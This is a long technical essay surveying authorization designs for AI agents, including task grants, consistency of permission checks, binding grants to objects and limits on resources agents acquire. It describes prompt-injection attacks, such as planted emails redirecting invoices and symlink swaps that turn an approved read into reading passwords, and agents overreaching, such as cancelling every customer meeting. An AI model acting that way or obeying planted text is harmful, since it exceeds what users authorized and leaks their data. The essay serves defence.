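Tokens are better for explaining a single request. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) points out that a record of the chain lets someone investigating an incident see who asked whom to act. Red Hat's demonstration also narrows permissions along the chain. Alice has access to engineering and finance, so an agent that covers engineering and administration can reach only engineering when it works for her.

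The two statements in the Slack example don't mention Dana. Auth0's model adds a statement that records who started the task, which an auditor would want. But Auth0 notes that its check on the tool doesn't use this statement, so the application has to check the user separately.

A company can combine the two approaches. Ibrahim and Li propose that tokens carry relations, such as the fact that a user has delegated work to an agent. A central system would add these relations to its stored statements and use both to decide each request. The company would get current decisions and a signed record of the delegation, but its agents would still depend on the central system being available.

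### Permissions that are out of date

A central store can also return an outdated answer. Large systems keep copies of their data in several places to respond quickly and survive failures, and a change takes time to reach every copy.

Checking a new version of a document against an old access list can cause what Pang and colleagues call the "new enemy" problem. Suppose Alice removes Bob from the list of people who can read a document, then asks Charlie to add confidential figures to it. If the server handling Bob's next request has the new document but an old copy of the access list, Bob can read the figures Charlie added.

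Zanzibar could prevent this by always reading the newest permissions, but that would mean slow communication between distant data centres on every check. Instead, when Charlie saves the figures, the document service gets a marker called a zookie from Zanzibar and stores it with the new version. The zookie records a time later than any permission change that came before the edit. When Bob tries to read the document, the service sends the zookie with its check, and Zanzibar must use permissions at least that recent:

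time of Alice's change < time in the zookie ≤ time of the permissions used

The check therefore reflects Alice's change. Most documents haven't changed recently, so Zanzibar can usually meet this condition with a nearby copy of the permissions.

This method still lets Bob briefly read the old version of the document, which does little harm because he could have read it before. An agent that could delete the document after losing permission would be much worse. Zanzibar therefore uses the newest permissions whenever someone wants to change content. A gateway for agents could sensibly do the same, accepting slightly old permissions for searches but not for deletions, payments or messages.

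OpenFGA has no zookies yet, although *Query Consistency Modes* says the project is considering something similar. By default, OpenFGA doesn't cache answers, so each check reads the database. A company that turns on caching can still request a fresh answer for a particular check. OpenFGA's sample code for choosing between cached and fresh answers seems to have its two branches swapped. It requests a fresh answer when a document hasn't just changed and may use the cache when it has, so a developer who copied the code could get outdated permissions right after a change.

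The hosted service is slower to apply changes. According to Auth0's *Query Consistency Modes*, two layers of caching can keep a deleted grant working for up to 20 seconds unless the application requests a fresh answer. AuthZed gives a default limit of about 5 seconds for SpiceDB, which also has its own version of the zookie. Even 20 seconds is short compared with Dana's ten-minute token, which would remain valid for five minutes on average. But an agent can make many calls in 20 seconds, so an administrator trying to stop one should make sure the gateway requests fresh answers.

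Task grants also change much more often than the permissions Zanzibar was built for. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes systems of this kind as best suited to large and relatively static sets of relationships. At peak rates in one week of 2018, Google's services sent Zanzibar about 170 checks for every write. An agent that made 20 calls during a task would cause about 10 checks per write, assuming that the application wrote the task's grants in one request and deleted them in another. Caching would save less work, and more checks would come soon after a change, when cached answers are most likely to be out of date. Google's figures therefore don't show whether OpenFGA would be fast enough for agents.

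### AuthZed's objection to narrower permissions

AuthZed lists "assuming attenuated permissions solve the problem" among five common mistakes in agent authorization. It agrees that an agent should have only some of its user's permissions, but says this arrangement doesn't last. Suppose Dana sets up an agent that answers customer questions, using some of her permissions. When she moves to another department, she loses access to customer records, so the agent stops working even though the company still needs it.

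The objection is a good one for agents that run for months, but it hardly affects the Slack task, which is over in ten minutes. If Dana loses access to the channel during that time, the company probably wants her agent to lose it too. The long-running agent shouldn't depend on Dana's job. An administrator could give it its own identity, grant it access to the customer records it needs, and make a team responsible for it. AuthZed also recommends separate identities for such agents, provided their permissions are narrow, so it objects to tying the agent to one person, not to narrowing its permissions.

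OpenFGA can support either arrangement, depending on which checks an application makes. OpenFGA's guide recommends checking both the user's access and the task's permission when an agent works inside the company's own application. Ibrahim and Li build the user check into their model, so an agent can open a folder only if the user who delegated the work can. An application that checks only the task's permission would let the agent continue after its user had lost access. That would keep customer service running, but a forgotten grant could also let an agent keep working for someone who had left the company.

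Another limit of narrow grants is that they can still allow harmful actions, even when agents have separate identities. In an example from AuthZed, a user tells an agent to "clear my schedule so I can focus this week", and the agent cancels all the user's customer meetings. A grant restricted to that calendar and that week would still allow every cancellation. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may also have permission to read each of several sources but not to reveal what they show in combination. For example, it could read a list of colleagues' job titles and a table of salaries by title, then post what each colleague earns. Surapani and colleagues count limits on such combinations among the main unsolved problems in the field.

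For these cases, AuthZed advises giving agents small tasks, checking on them often and monitoring what they do. AuthZed sells software for controlling agents' permissions, and it tells readers to be sceptical of anyone with advice about AI because "Most of them are selling something. That includes us." The same caution applies to Auth0's case for task grants, since Auth0 sells the system that stores them.

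## Software that writes the grant from the task

OpenFGA can enforce a grant for one Slack channel, but Dana's application first has to work out which channel the task needs. Dana won't write a grant by hand for every request, and no administrator can write them all in advance. If a language model writes the grant from her request, the gateway will have an explicit permission to check, but the model will have inferred that permission.

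In Auth0's intent-based authorization, the application gives a model the user's request and the available tools before the agent starts. The model picks the tools the request needs, and the application stores that selection as a task grant. Auth0 calls this translation from words to permissions the most complex part of the process and considers it unsolved. For example, "schedule a meeting" might cover only the calendar invitation, or also checking people's availability, booking a room and posting on Slack.

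Auth0 relies on the later check to keep the agent safe when the inference is wrong. That check stops an agent from exceeding its grant, but it can't correct a grant that is too broad. In Auth0's example attack, someone alters the user's request by appending an instruction to export all customer contacts. If the planning model reads the altered request and lists the export tool, the application will grant access to it, and the check will return true.

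### What one sentence leaves out

Suppose Dana tells an agent to "send the March invoice to Acme". The ideal grant lets it look up Acme in the customer directory, read invoice `inv-0331`, and send that invoice once to `billing@acme.example`. Dana didn't mention the directory, the invoice number or the address.

A planning model refers to resources by name, so software must match each name to the identifier that the grant needs. If it can't, Auth0 advises refusing and asking the user to be more specific, because a broad grant would defeat the purpose. If the directory lists both Acme Ltd and Acme Tools, for example, the software can resolve the ambiguity by asking Dana one question. An error is harder to catch when the name matches exactly one customer and it's the wrong one.

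### Choosing scopes by likeness or by plan

Software can choose OAuth scopes by comparing their meaning with the task. Zhou and Zhang describe two systems that do this, one by El Helou and colleagues and one called CAPMAS. For Dana's request, `invoices.read` and `mail.send` would be natural matches. But the comparison could also select `invoices.delete`, which the task doesn't require, because it concerns invoices. It could miss `contacts.read`, which the agent needs, because that scope has little in common with her sentence. CAPMAS puts the chosen scopes in Macaroons, which prevent agents from widening them when they delegate but don't correct a mistaken choice.

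Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, start from the agent's plan instead. The agent lists the calls it intends to make. MiniScope looks up which scopes allow each call, using the services' public documentation, and finds the cheapest set that covers the whole plan. By default, a scope's cost is the number of different API calls it allows:

minimize Σ cost(*s*) × *x*(*s*)

Here *x*(*s*) is 1 if MiniScope selects scope *s* and 0 if it doesn't. Each call in the plan needs at least one selected scope that allows it. MiniScope then prompts the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't already have. It keeps the real credentials and checks every call, so the agent can't submit a harmless plan and then use the credentials for something else.

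Suppose the relevant services offer these scopes:

| Scope | API calls it allows | Calls it covers in Dana's plan |
|---|---|---|
| `contacts.read` | 3 | Look up Acme |
| `invoices.read` | 4 | Read the invoice |
| `records.read` | 6 | Look up Acme and read the invoice |
| `mail.send` | 2 | Send the email |

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call gives a total weight of 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. Choosing `records.read` and `mail.send` gives 6 + 2 = 8, so the solver picks that pair. If `records.read` also allows the agent to read payslips, the set with the lower total is the more dangerous one. Zhu and colleagues let developers change the weights, but somebody then has to decide how many invoice calls should count as much as one payslip call. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope doesn't discuss whether its smallest set is unique.

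Counting calls also doesn't measure how much data each call can reach. Zhu and colleagues found that Google Calendar's scope for reading events in general allows fewer kinds of call than its scope for reading only events the user owns, so MiniScope treats the general scope as the narrower one. It also treats a scope for public events and a scope for owned events as equivalent because both allow the same calls.

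MiniScope's result also depends on the plan, because the smallest set of scopes for an excessive plan is still excessive. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. Zhu and colleagues also say that MiniScope's guarantees don't cover attacks that change a call's arguments within a granted scope, for example by replacing the recipient of Dana's email.

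### Rules for recipients and invoices

A grant can stop the invoice from going to the wrong address if it restricts the arguments of each call as well as the tool. In simplified form, such a policy might contain these rules:

```
allow find_contact when name == "Acme"
allow read_invoice when id == "inv-0331"
allow send_email   when to == "billing@acme.example"
```

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to write rules like these from the user's request. Ordinary code then checks each call against the rules. It applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow it, and blocks any call that no rule covers. Progent can also revise the rules as the agent works.

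*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes a system called Conseca that also has a model write a policy for each task. The model gets the request and facts that a developer has marked as trusted, such as the company's email addresses, but never the contents of emails or files. It writes a short reason for each rule so a person can review the policy before the agent starts or audit it later.

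Conseca's rules use regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. In the paper's sample policy, the recipient rule matches any address that contains the company's domain. A similar rule for Acme would accept `eve@acme.example.attacker.test`, which contains `@acme.example`. The code would enforce the rule as written and let the email go to a stranger. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest simpler conditions for future versions. A rule requiring the address to end in `@acme.example` would reject the attacker's address.

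*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to resources instead of tools. Each application supplies a function that takes a call and its arguments and returns the permission required. For example, a call to read `inv-0331` might require read access to that invoice under the customer Acme. AC4A then checks whether the user's grants cover that permission. One grant therefore applies to every tool that reads the invoice. It also applies on a website, where AC4A hides whatever the agent isn't allowed to see.

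AC4A leaves the choice of a task's permissions to the user or a model. The user can write them or approve a model's draft. In a mode called YOLO, a model adds whatever permission the agent lacks, and the agent tries again. Sharma and Grossman call that mode "not secure at all" apart from the log it keeps.

The function that maps calls to permissions can itself infer what a call does from its name. Sharma and Grossman's sample code for a calendar classifies an API call as creating something if its name contains a word such as *create* or *add*, as changing something if it contains a word such as *update* or *edit*, and as a read otherwise. The code would therefore classify `delete_event` as a read. If an accounting application copied this approach, `send_invoice` would also count as a read, and an agent with permission to read Acme's invoice could send it.

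On websites, AC4A leaves any part of a page visible if its mapping doesn't cover it. A redesign that breaks the mapping could therefore expose a calendar that AC4A used to hide. Sharma and Grossman consider the work of writing and maintaining these mappings to be AC4A's most significant practical limitation.

### Blocked tasks and excessive grants

As with wrong tags, people notice missing access much sooner than excessive access, so they will complain much more about grants that are too narrow. This gives developers a reason to make grants broader. An evaluation has to measure both errors, because a system that blocks everything never grants excessive access but can't complete any tasks.

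| System and test | Model | Tasks completed | Unauthorized actions | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent on AgentDojo (banking, Slack, travel and office work) | GPT-4o | About the same as without Progent | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Not reported |
| Progent on ASB (ten kinds of agent) | GPT-4o | About the same as without Progent | Successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9% | Not reported |
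| Conseca on 20 file and email tasks, five runs each | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.0 of 20, against 14.0 without a policy | Blocked one planted instruction where it was inappropriate | Seconds per task, by estimate |

With Conseca, the agent completed an average of two fewer tasks out of 20. Conseca blocked steps that weren't strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file for a summary, and the agent then failed to find another way. The agent did about as well under a fixed rule that banned only deletion, completing 12.2 tasks, as it did with Conseca, so its poor handling of refusals probably caused part of the loss.

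The evidence that Conseca prevents excessive grants is thin. Tsai and Bagdasarian planted one email asking the agent to forward messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. This is the correct behavior, but a test with one email can't show how well Conseca would resist more varied attacks.

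Shi and colleagues tested Progent against many more attacks. They left out two that tried to steer the agent to a different legitimate hotel, since rules on tool calls can't prevent those. On AgentDojo they also let the agent use harmless read-only tools freely, so the result mainly covers actions that change or send something. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved hostile tools with names and descriptions much like those of the tools the task needed, so labels misled the model that wrote the rules too.

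This protection may matter less for newer models. Without Progent, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time, and Progent reduced that to 0.5%. It therefore prevented about 6 successful attacks in every 100 attempts, compared with about 39 for GPT-4o.

For MiniScope, Zhu and colleagues generated about 2,600 requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. When language models chose the scopes instead of the solver, proprietary models found the smallest set 70–83% of the time and open models 20–34%. These figures measure agreement with MiniScope's definition of "smallest", which doesn't account for how dangerous each call is. They also don't show whether the wrong choices were too broad or too narrow. MiniScope added 1–6% to running time according to the paper's abstract, or 1–7% according to its introduction.

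The evidence for AC4A is weaker. Sharma and Grossman demonstrated it with GPT-5.4-mini on a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking. AC4A blocked the calls it should have, including a request for July's calendar from an agent with access only to June's. The researchers chose those requests to show how the system works, and they report no success rate or overhead.

Counting attacks also misses permissions that no attack used. If a grant lets Dana's agent email anyone and the benchmark contains no attack on email, the result looks as good as it would if the grant covered only one address. Zhou and Zhang therefore recommend that evaluators also check which unauthorized effects remain possible.

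### Facts and permission

While looking for Acme's address, Dana's agent might find an email saying that invoices should now go to `accounts@acme-pay.example`. The email could be from Acme or a fraudster. Zhou and Zhang argue that information an agent finds may inform a decision without granting authority. Under this principle, the email is a reason to check Acme's address but doesn't authorize the agent to send an invoice to the new one.

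An action can help with the task without being permitted. Zhou and Zhang describe Task Shield, a system that checks whether each action contributes to what the user asked for, and they class this check as a test of relevance, not a grant. Copying in Acme's accountant might well be relevant to sending an invoice, but Dana hasn't allowed it.

The principle is sound but hard to apply when the task leaves out details. Dana authorized sending the invoice to "Acme" without giving an address, so whatever source supplies the address determines who receives it. The vaguer the grant, the more a source that is only supposed to provide information can determine. A company therefore needs to specify which source may supply each missing detail. For instance, addresses could come only from the customer directory, and invoice numbers only from the accounting system. As with tags, anyone who can edit the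 directory then has some control over where invoices go.

Applying such a rule requires a record of where each fact came from. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping this record separate from the record of delegated authority, and checking both when the agent makes a call. A valid delegation from Dana would then not be enough if the recipient's address had come from an unverified email.

Conseca applies the principle strictly by keeping untrusted text away from the model that writes the policy. This protection depends on the developer choosing the trusted facts well. Conseca's prototype trusts file names, so if the agent saves attachments under the names their senders gave them, a stranger can put text into the list of files that the policy model reads. Tsai and Bagdasarian recognize a similar risk with email addresses, which can be long enough to contain instructions.

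The strict approach also rules out some reasonable tasks. If Dana asks an agent to carry out the tasks in her manager's email, Conseca can't predict the necessary actions because its policy model can't read the email. Dana has deliberately let the email influence what the agent does, so ignoring it would be too strict, but it shouldn't be able to authorize anything she couldn't do herself. The agent also needs to verify that the email came from her manager.

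### Fixed and revised grants

A grant written before the agent reads anything untrusted can't be influenced by text the agent finds later. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that takes this approach. CapScope sets a limit on the whole task's authority before any project text or tool output is available. An agent can pass part of that authority to a helper, but the limit stays the same.

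The agent may not know what it needs when the software writes the grant. If Acme's address is missing at that point, a fixed grant for Dana's task must either allow any recipient or block the email. Looking up the address in a trusted directory first solves this for Dana's task, but not for tasks whose steps depend on what the agent discovers.

Progent revises its rules instead. After each call, a model decides whether the result might justify a change, without seeing the result itself. If so, the model reads the result and proposes new rules. Progent then uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, to look for a call that the new rules would allow and the old ones wouldn't. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, Progent applies a new policy *P*′ automatically only if:

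*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Any other change counts as an expansion and goes to an approver, which can be a person or a rule. In Dana's task, the solver would classify changes to the email rule as follows:

| Recipients allowed before | Recipients allowed after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone at `acme.example` | `billing@acme.example` | Applied automatically |
| `billing@acme.example` | That address and `eve@attacker.test` | Needs approval |
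| `billing@acme.example` | `accounts@acme-pay.example` | Needs approval |
| Anyone | `accounts@acme-pay.example` | Applied automatically |

The last row shows a gap in what Progent guarantees. A grant won't grow without approval, but it can still be wrong. If the original policy allows any recipient, a fraudulent email can lead the model to restrict the policy to the fraudster's address, and Progent will accept the change because it narrows the policy. The agent gains no new permission, but it can then send the invoice only to the fraudster.

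*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's output could cause Progent's updates to loosen its rules. The check on expansions addresses this, provided the approver refuses bad ones. Shi and colleagues compared several ways of handling updates on AgentDojo:

| Handling of updates | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
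| First policy stays fixed | 2.5% |
| All updates accepted | 1.0% |
| Narrowing accepted, expansions refused | Slightly below 1.0% |
| Careful reviewer checks the first policy and each expansion | 0% |

The first policy provided most of the protection, but accepting every update was safer than accepting none and let the agent complete more tasks. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so tightening the rules as the agent gathered information probably did more good than loosening them did harm. Progent accepted every expansion in the test that produced its headline result of 1.0%, so the solver's check on expansions contributed nothing to that result.

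The 0% depends on Shi and colleagues' assumption that the reviewer would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients and would reject every malicious address. Real people are less reliable, as Anthropic's study of permission prompts showed. The 6% applies to individual updates, so the share of tasks that interrupt the user could be higher. If every task involved five updates and each had an independent 6% chance of being an expansion, about 27% of tasks would need at least one approval.

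Refusing an expansion can also let an attacker stop a legitimate task. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope asks for permission to send and delete messages together. The user refuses, so the email isn't deleted, but the reply isn't sent either. Separate requests for sending and deleting would have let the user approve the reply alone.

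*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* argues that a useful agent's authority must be able to change during a task, but that more consequential changes should be harder to make. Progent can already do this roughly, because its approval rules can differ between tools. For Dana's task, the software could automatically approve reading a second Acme invoice but always ask her before adding a recipient. It should show her the new address and where the agent found it, since the address alone may look plausible.

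## Tying a grant to the object the agent touches

Suppose Dana approves a grant that lets an agent delete the database `orders-test-2024`. Before the agent acts, a colleague deletes that database and reuses its name for a new one that holds customer records. The grant still matches the name, so the agent deletes the new database. Dana had read the grant carefully and it named a single resource, but by then the name referred to a different database.

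A grant that used a permanent identifier, which a service assigns once and never reuses, would have failed safely because the new database would have had a different identifier. Even without reuse, someone can point a name at another object, as with a link to a file, or a name can match several objects, so that software has to choose among them.

### A new user with an old name

Two cases from AWS show how names can cause problems. Neither is specifically about AI agents, but an agent on AWS uses the same kinds of identity and machine as any other program.

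AWS's *Use user IDs in IAM policies for access control and automation* gives the example of an employee, John Doe, whose username, `j.doe`, appears in his company's policies. John leaves, and the company deletes his account. Jane Doe then joins and gets the same username, which gives her all of John's permissions, although nobody decided that she should have them.

An AWS trust policy lists who may take on a role. When an administrator enters a particular user or role in the policy's `Principal` element, AWS saves a permanent ID instead of the name. Administrators rarely see the ID because the console translates it back into a name. According to AWS, saving the ID reduces the risk that someone will gain access by deleting a user or role and recreating it under the same name. An agent with permission to manage roles could try this too.

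The protection doesn't cover the `aws:PrincipalArn` condition, which compares a role's full address, including its name. AWS doesn't convert that address to an ID.

| Where a policy refers to the role `report-agent` | What AWS compares | After someone deletes and recreates `report-agent` |
|---|---|---|
| `Principal` element of a trust policy | The permanent ID | The new role has no access |
| `aws:PrincipalArn` condition | The address, including the name | The new role has the old role's access |

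Permanent IDs can also lock out people who should have access. AWS re:Post's *Unable to access the S3 bucket after the IAM user was recreated* describes a customer who recreated a user under the same name, after which the user could no longer open a storage bucket. The bucket's policy still contained the old user's ID, so the customer had to enter the new user in the policy. A company that rebuilt its agents' roles with every software release would have to repair its policies each time, and might well switch to the condition that uses names.

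### A search that could return a stranger's image

A virtual machine on AWS starts from an image, a stored copy of an operating system and other software. Each image has its own ID, but customers usually want the latest version, so many programs search for the newest image whose name fits a pattern. Anyone can publish an image in AWS's public catalogue.

Datadog Security Labs' *whoAMI* (2025) explains how an attacker could exploit an image search that doesn't specify an owner. The attacker can publish a newer image with a matching name. The program picks it because it is the newest, and the attacker's software then runs inside the customer's account.

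Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found the faulty search in about 1% of the organizations it monitors, though these may not be typical of all AWS users. AWS had made the mistake too. With AWS's agreement, the researchers published two exact copies of official images and recorded tens of thousands of events in which AWS's own systems used them. AWS fixed the problem three days after the initial report and said the affected systems were not in production and had no access to customer data. It also said it had found no evidence in its logs of anyone except the researchers using the technique.

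A program can avoid the problem by specifying the owner's account in its search. Since December 2024, customers have also been able to restrict their whole account to images from owners they trust. Both methods tie the permission to a publisher instead of a particular image, so a trusted publisher can still release a bad one. Specifying the exact image ID would keep out a bad new release, but somebody would have to approve every security update. For a well-known publisher, trusting the owner is probably the better choice.

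### Checking the file behind a link

On a developer's computer, an agent can itself change what a name refers to. It can do this with a symbolic link, a file that redirects programs that open it to another file. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) cites a flaw in which six coding assistants wrote to a file in the user's home directory through a link in the project. Their approval prompts showed only the link's name.

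Commey's system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), finds the object before deciding whether to allow an operation, then checks that the operation reaches that object. ZTAC assumes an attacker already controls the model. It runs the agent in a sandbox, where the operating system stops the agent from directly reading the project's files, using the network or starting other programs. The agent must send each request to a broker outside the sandbox. The broker finds the actual file, applies the policy to it, asks a reviewer if necessary, and carries out the request.

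An early version of ZTAC had a flaw that shows why one check isn't enough:

1. The agent asks to read `cert.txt`, which is a link to a test certificate, `certs/dev.pem`.
2. The broker follows the link and shows the reviewer a request to read `certs/dev.pem`. The reviewer approves it.
3. The agent runs a script that points `cert.txt` at `.env`, where the project keeps its passwords.
4. The agent sends its original request again, with the approval attached.

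The early version compared only the text of the request, which still contained `cert.txt`, so the approval matched and covered the passwords. The current version follows the link again at step 4, finds `.env` instead of the approved certificate, and rejects the approval.

Commey found a similar flaw in approvals for git commits. After a reviewer approved a typo correction, the agent could add a backdoor to the staged files. An approval now covers the exact content the reviewer saw. The same fix works for a GitHub label that stays in place while the code changes.

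A background program could swap a folder for a link after the broker's last check but before it opens the file. The broker therefore opens the project folder and follows the path one step at a time, refusing any link. When reading a file, it also compares the file's inode number, which the file system uses to identify it, with the number it checked earlier. As a second defence, ZTAC stops the agent's scripts from starting other programs, so none can remain running. The swap worked in all ten trials with both defences off, and in none with either one on.

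### How well ZTAC works

Commey wrote 74 scripted attacks and ran them against several setups. After each attack, the test checked whether it had succeeded, for example by looking for a stolen password in a server's log.

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks held for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 74 | 0 |
| List of allowed tools | 66 | 0 |
| List of allowed tools and a sandbox for commands | 56 | 0 |
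| ZTAC's broker without the agent's sandbox | 12 | 13 |
| Full ZTAC | 2 | 14 |

The two successful attacks sent a secret key to a permitted address, once encoded and once split into two halves. ZTAC controls where an agent can send data, but it can't detect every disguised secret. The 14 attacks held for review count as contained only if the reviewer refuses them.

Only part of this improvement comes from tying permissions to objects. Commey also removed ZTAC's defences one at a time. When the broker applied its policy to the requested name instead of the actual file, five more attacks succeeded. When approvals no longer covered the object, two more succeeded, including one of those five. Removing the approval requirement let through 18 more, and removing the agent's sandbox let through 10. Object checks therefore stop fairly few attacks, but a person who is shown a misleading name can't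 stop those attacks by reading more carefully.

ZTAC completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, with eight approval prompts, but only four of seven longer workflows. The three failures involved creating a separate Python environment, building software with a program that starts other programs, and committing changes to git without first selecting them. The simpler setups completed all seven. A request that did nothing took 4.0 milliseconds, and running a Python program took about 26 milliseconds instead of 8. Blocked builds would be much more likely than these delays to make a developer turn ZTAC off.

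Commey wrote both the attacks and the defence, and tested them on one small Python project on a Mac, using scripted requests instead of a working agent. While building the tests, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC, seven of which were gaps between a name and an object. More such gaps seem likely in a larger project. ZTAC also assumes that no outside program, such as the developer's editor, changes the project during a request.

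ZTAC still depends on names for outside services. It matches internet addresses by host name, so it would allow a permitted name that leads to a machine on the company's internal network. An approval can cover the exact text of a request to a cloud service, including a volume's ID, but the broker cannot look up which environment the volume belongs to. It would not have been able to do so for the unverified volume ID at PocketOS either. ZTAC relies on the service to connect each ID to the right object and enforce its own limits. Zhou and Zhang write that such systems in general are only as precise as the mapping from their policies to the requests and objects they control.

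### Resources that don't exist yet

A grant can't include the ID of a machine that the agent hasn't created yet. Dana could give the agent permission to create one machine, but that doesn't specify what the agent may do with the machine afterwards.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give the example of a task that is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only machine. The price, the order and the delivery receipt are all correct, but the machine comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks. An order that delivered a harmless machine could produce exactly the same records, so a rule that uses only those records has to treat both machines alike. The system must either inspect what arrives or get a reliable limit from the provider beforehand.

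AWS's separate permission for passing a role could prevent this particular mistake, but Zhu and Wang want one set of rules that also covers accounts, credentials, online services and new agents. In their proposal, an agent gets a new resource in six steps:

1. The agent proposes to rent the machine, and the system checks the proposal against the task's grant.
2. The system reserves the money and sends the order with a unique key.
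3. The provider creates the machine and returns the same key in its receipt. A broker quarantines the machine by keeping its credentials in a vault that the agent can't open.
4. A program called a resolver reads the provider's records to identify the machine and determine what it can do.
5. A monitor adds the machine to a list of everything already active under the same authority, and admits it only if the total stays within the limit.
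6. The agent receives a reference to the machine but never its credentials. The broker checks the permission again at every use.

For the $20 machine, the resolver finds the administrator's credential at step 4, and the monitor rejects the machine at step 5. The machine may keep costing money until somebody deletes it, but the agent can't use it.

### A limit on total holdings

If *H* is the set of active resources and *x* is the new one, the monitor admits *x* only if:

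safe(*H* ∪ {*x*}) = true

An administrator defines *safe* as a rule about the whole set. For example, a company might allow only one active worker agent at a time and forbid anyone to hold both a credential for reading customer records and one for publishing on the web.

| Already active | New resource | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A worker | Admitted |
| One worker | A free worker under another account name | Refused |
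| A credential for reading customer records | A credential for publishing | Refused |
| One worker that still runs after a refund | Another worker | Refused |
| Nothing, because the provider has confirmed the only worker's deletion | Another worker | Admitted |

A spending limit would miss the free worker, and the dangerous pair would pass if each credential were checked separately. The first worker still counts towards the shared limit after the company's refund because it can still act. A second grant doesn't reset the count either if it comes from the same issuer, for the same controlling party, under the same version of the policy. The four budgets that the trip-planning agent Atlas handed out had no such shared limit.

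Zhu and Wang accept only rules that remain satisfied when an agent loses a resource or some of its permissions, so an expired credential can't put the agent over its limit. But such a rule can't require an agent to keep at least one backup, so a company would need a separate check for that. Somebody also has to think of the dangerous combinations in advance. Surapani and colleagues describe the problem of harmless permissions becoming harmful together as unsolved, and much of that problem remains.

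### What the tests and proofs assume

Zhu and Wang prove eight safety properties, including that payment and delivery alone never make a resource usable. They tested the rules on 60 simulated sequences, with 810 events and five kinds of resource. The system accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. A separate checker gave the same results on all 60 and detected all 89 cases of tampering in another test. Because Zhu and Wang designed both the rules and the sequences, these perfect scores mainly show that the software follows the rules.

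Another test connected MCP to Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorized request to start a container. However, a container on a test system is much easier to inspect than an account at a commercial provider. MCP client software from Codex and Gemini completed all 54 calls to a local test server, which is evidence of compatibility but not of security.

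The proofs depend heavily on the provider, whose records must be authentic and include every detail about a resource that the policy requires. If a detail is missing, the resolver must assume a safe upper limit or refuse. The provider must also return the order's unique key and be able to report definitively whether the order finished. Otherwise, a lost reply could leave a resource in quarantine indefinitely.

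Every order, delivery and later use must also go through the broker. If a provider can send a credential only to the agent, the company must either put a gateway in front of the resource or not use the resource. The final permission check and the action must happen as one step, so that nobody can revoke the permission between them. Many existing services would probably need changes to support this.

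Zhu and Wang also compared their requirements with material from five outside sources. No single one of the 32 items they examined supplied everything the monitor needs, so a company would have to combine several kinds of record and write a resolver for each type of resource. Routine resources would take less work, because ordinary software could create a machine from a fixed template, check its settings, and give the agent a grant for the new machine's ID. That wouldn't work for an agent that has to find and sign up for an unfamiliar service, because the company has no template for it and may know little about what the provider will deliver.
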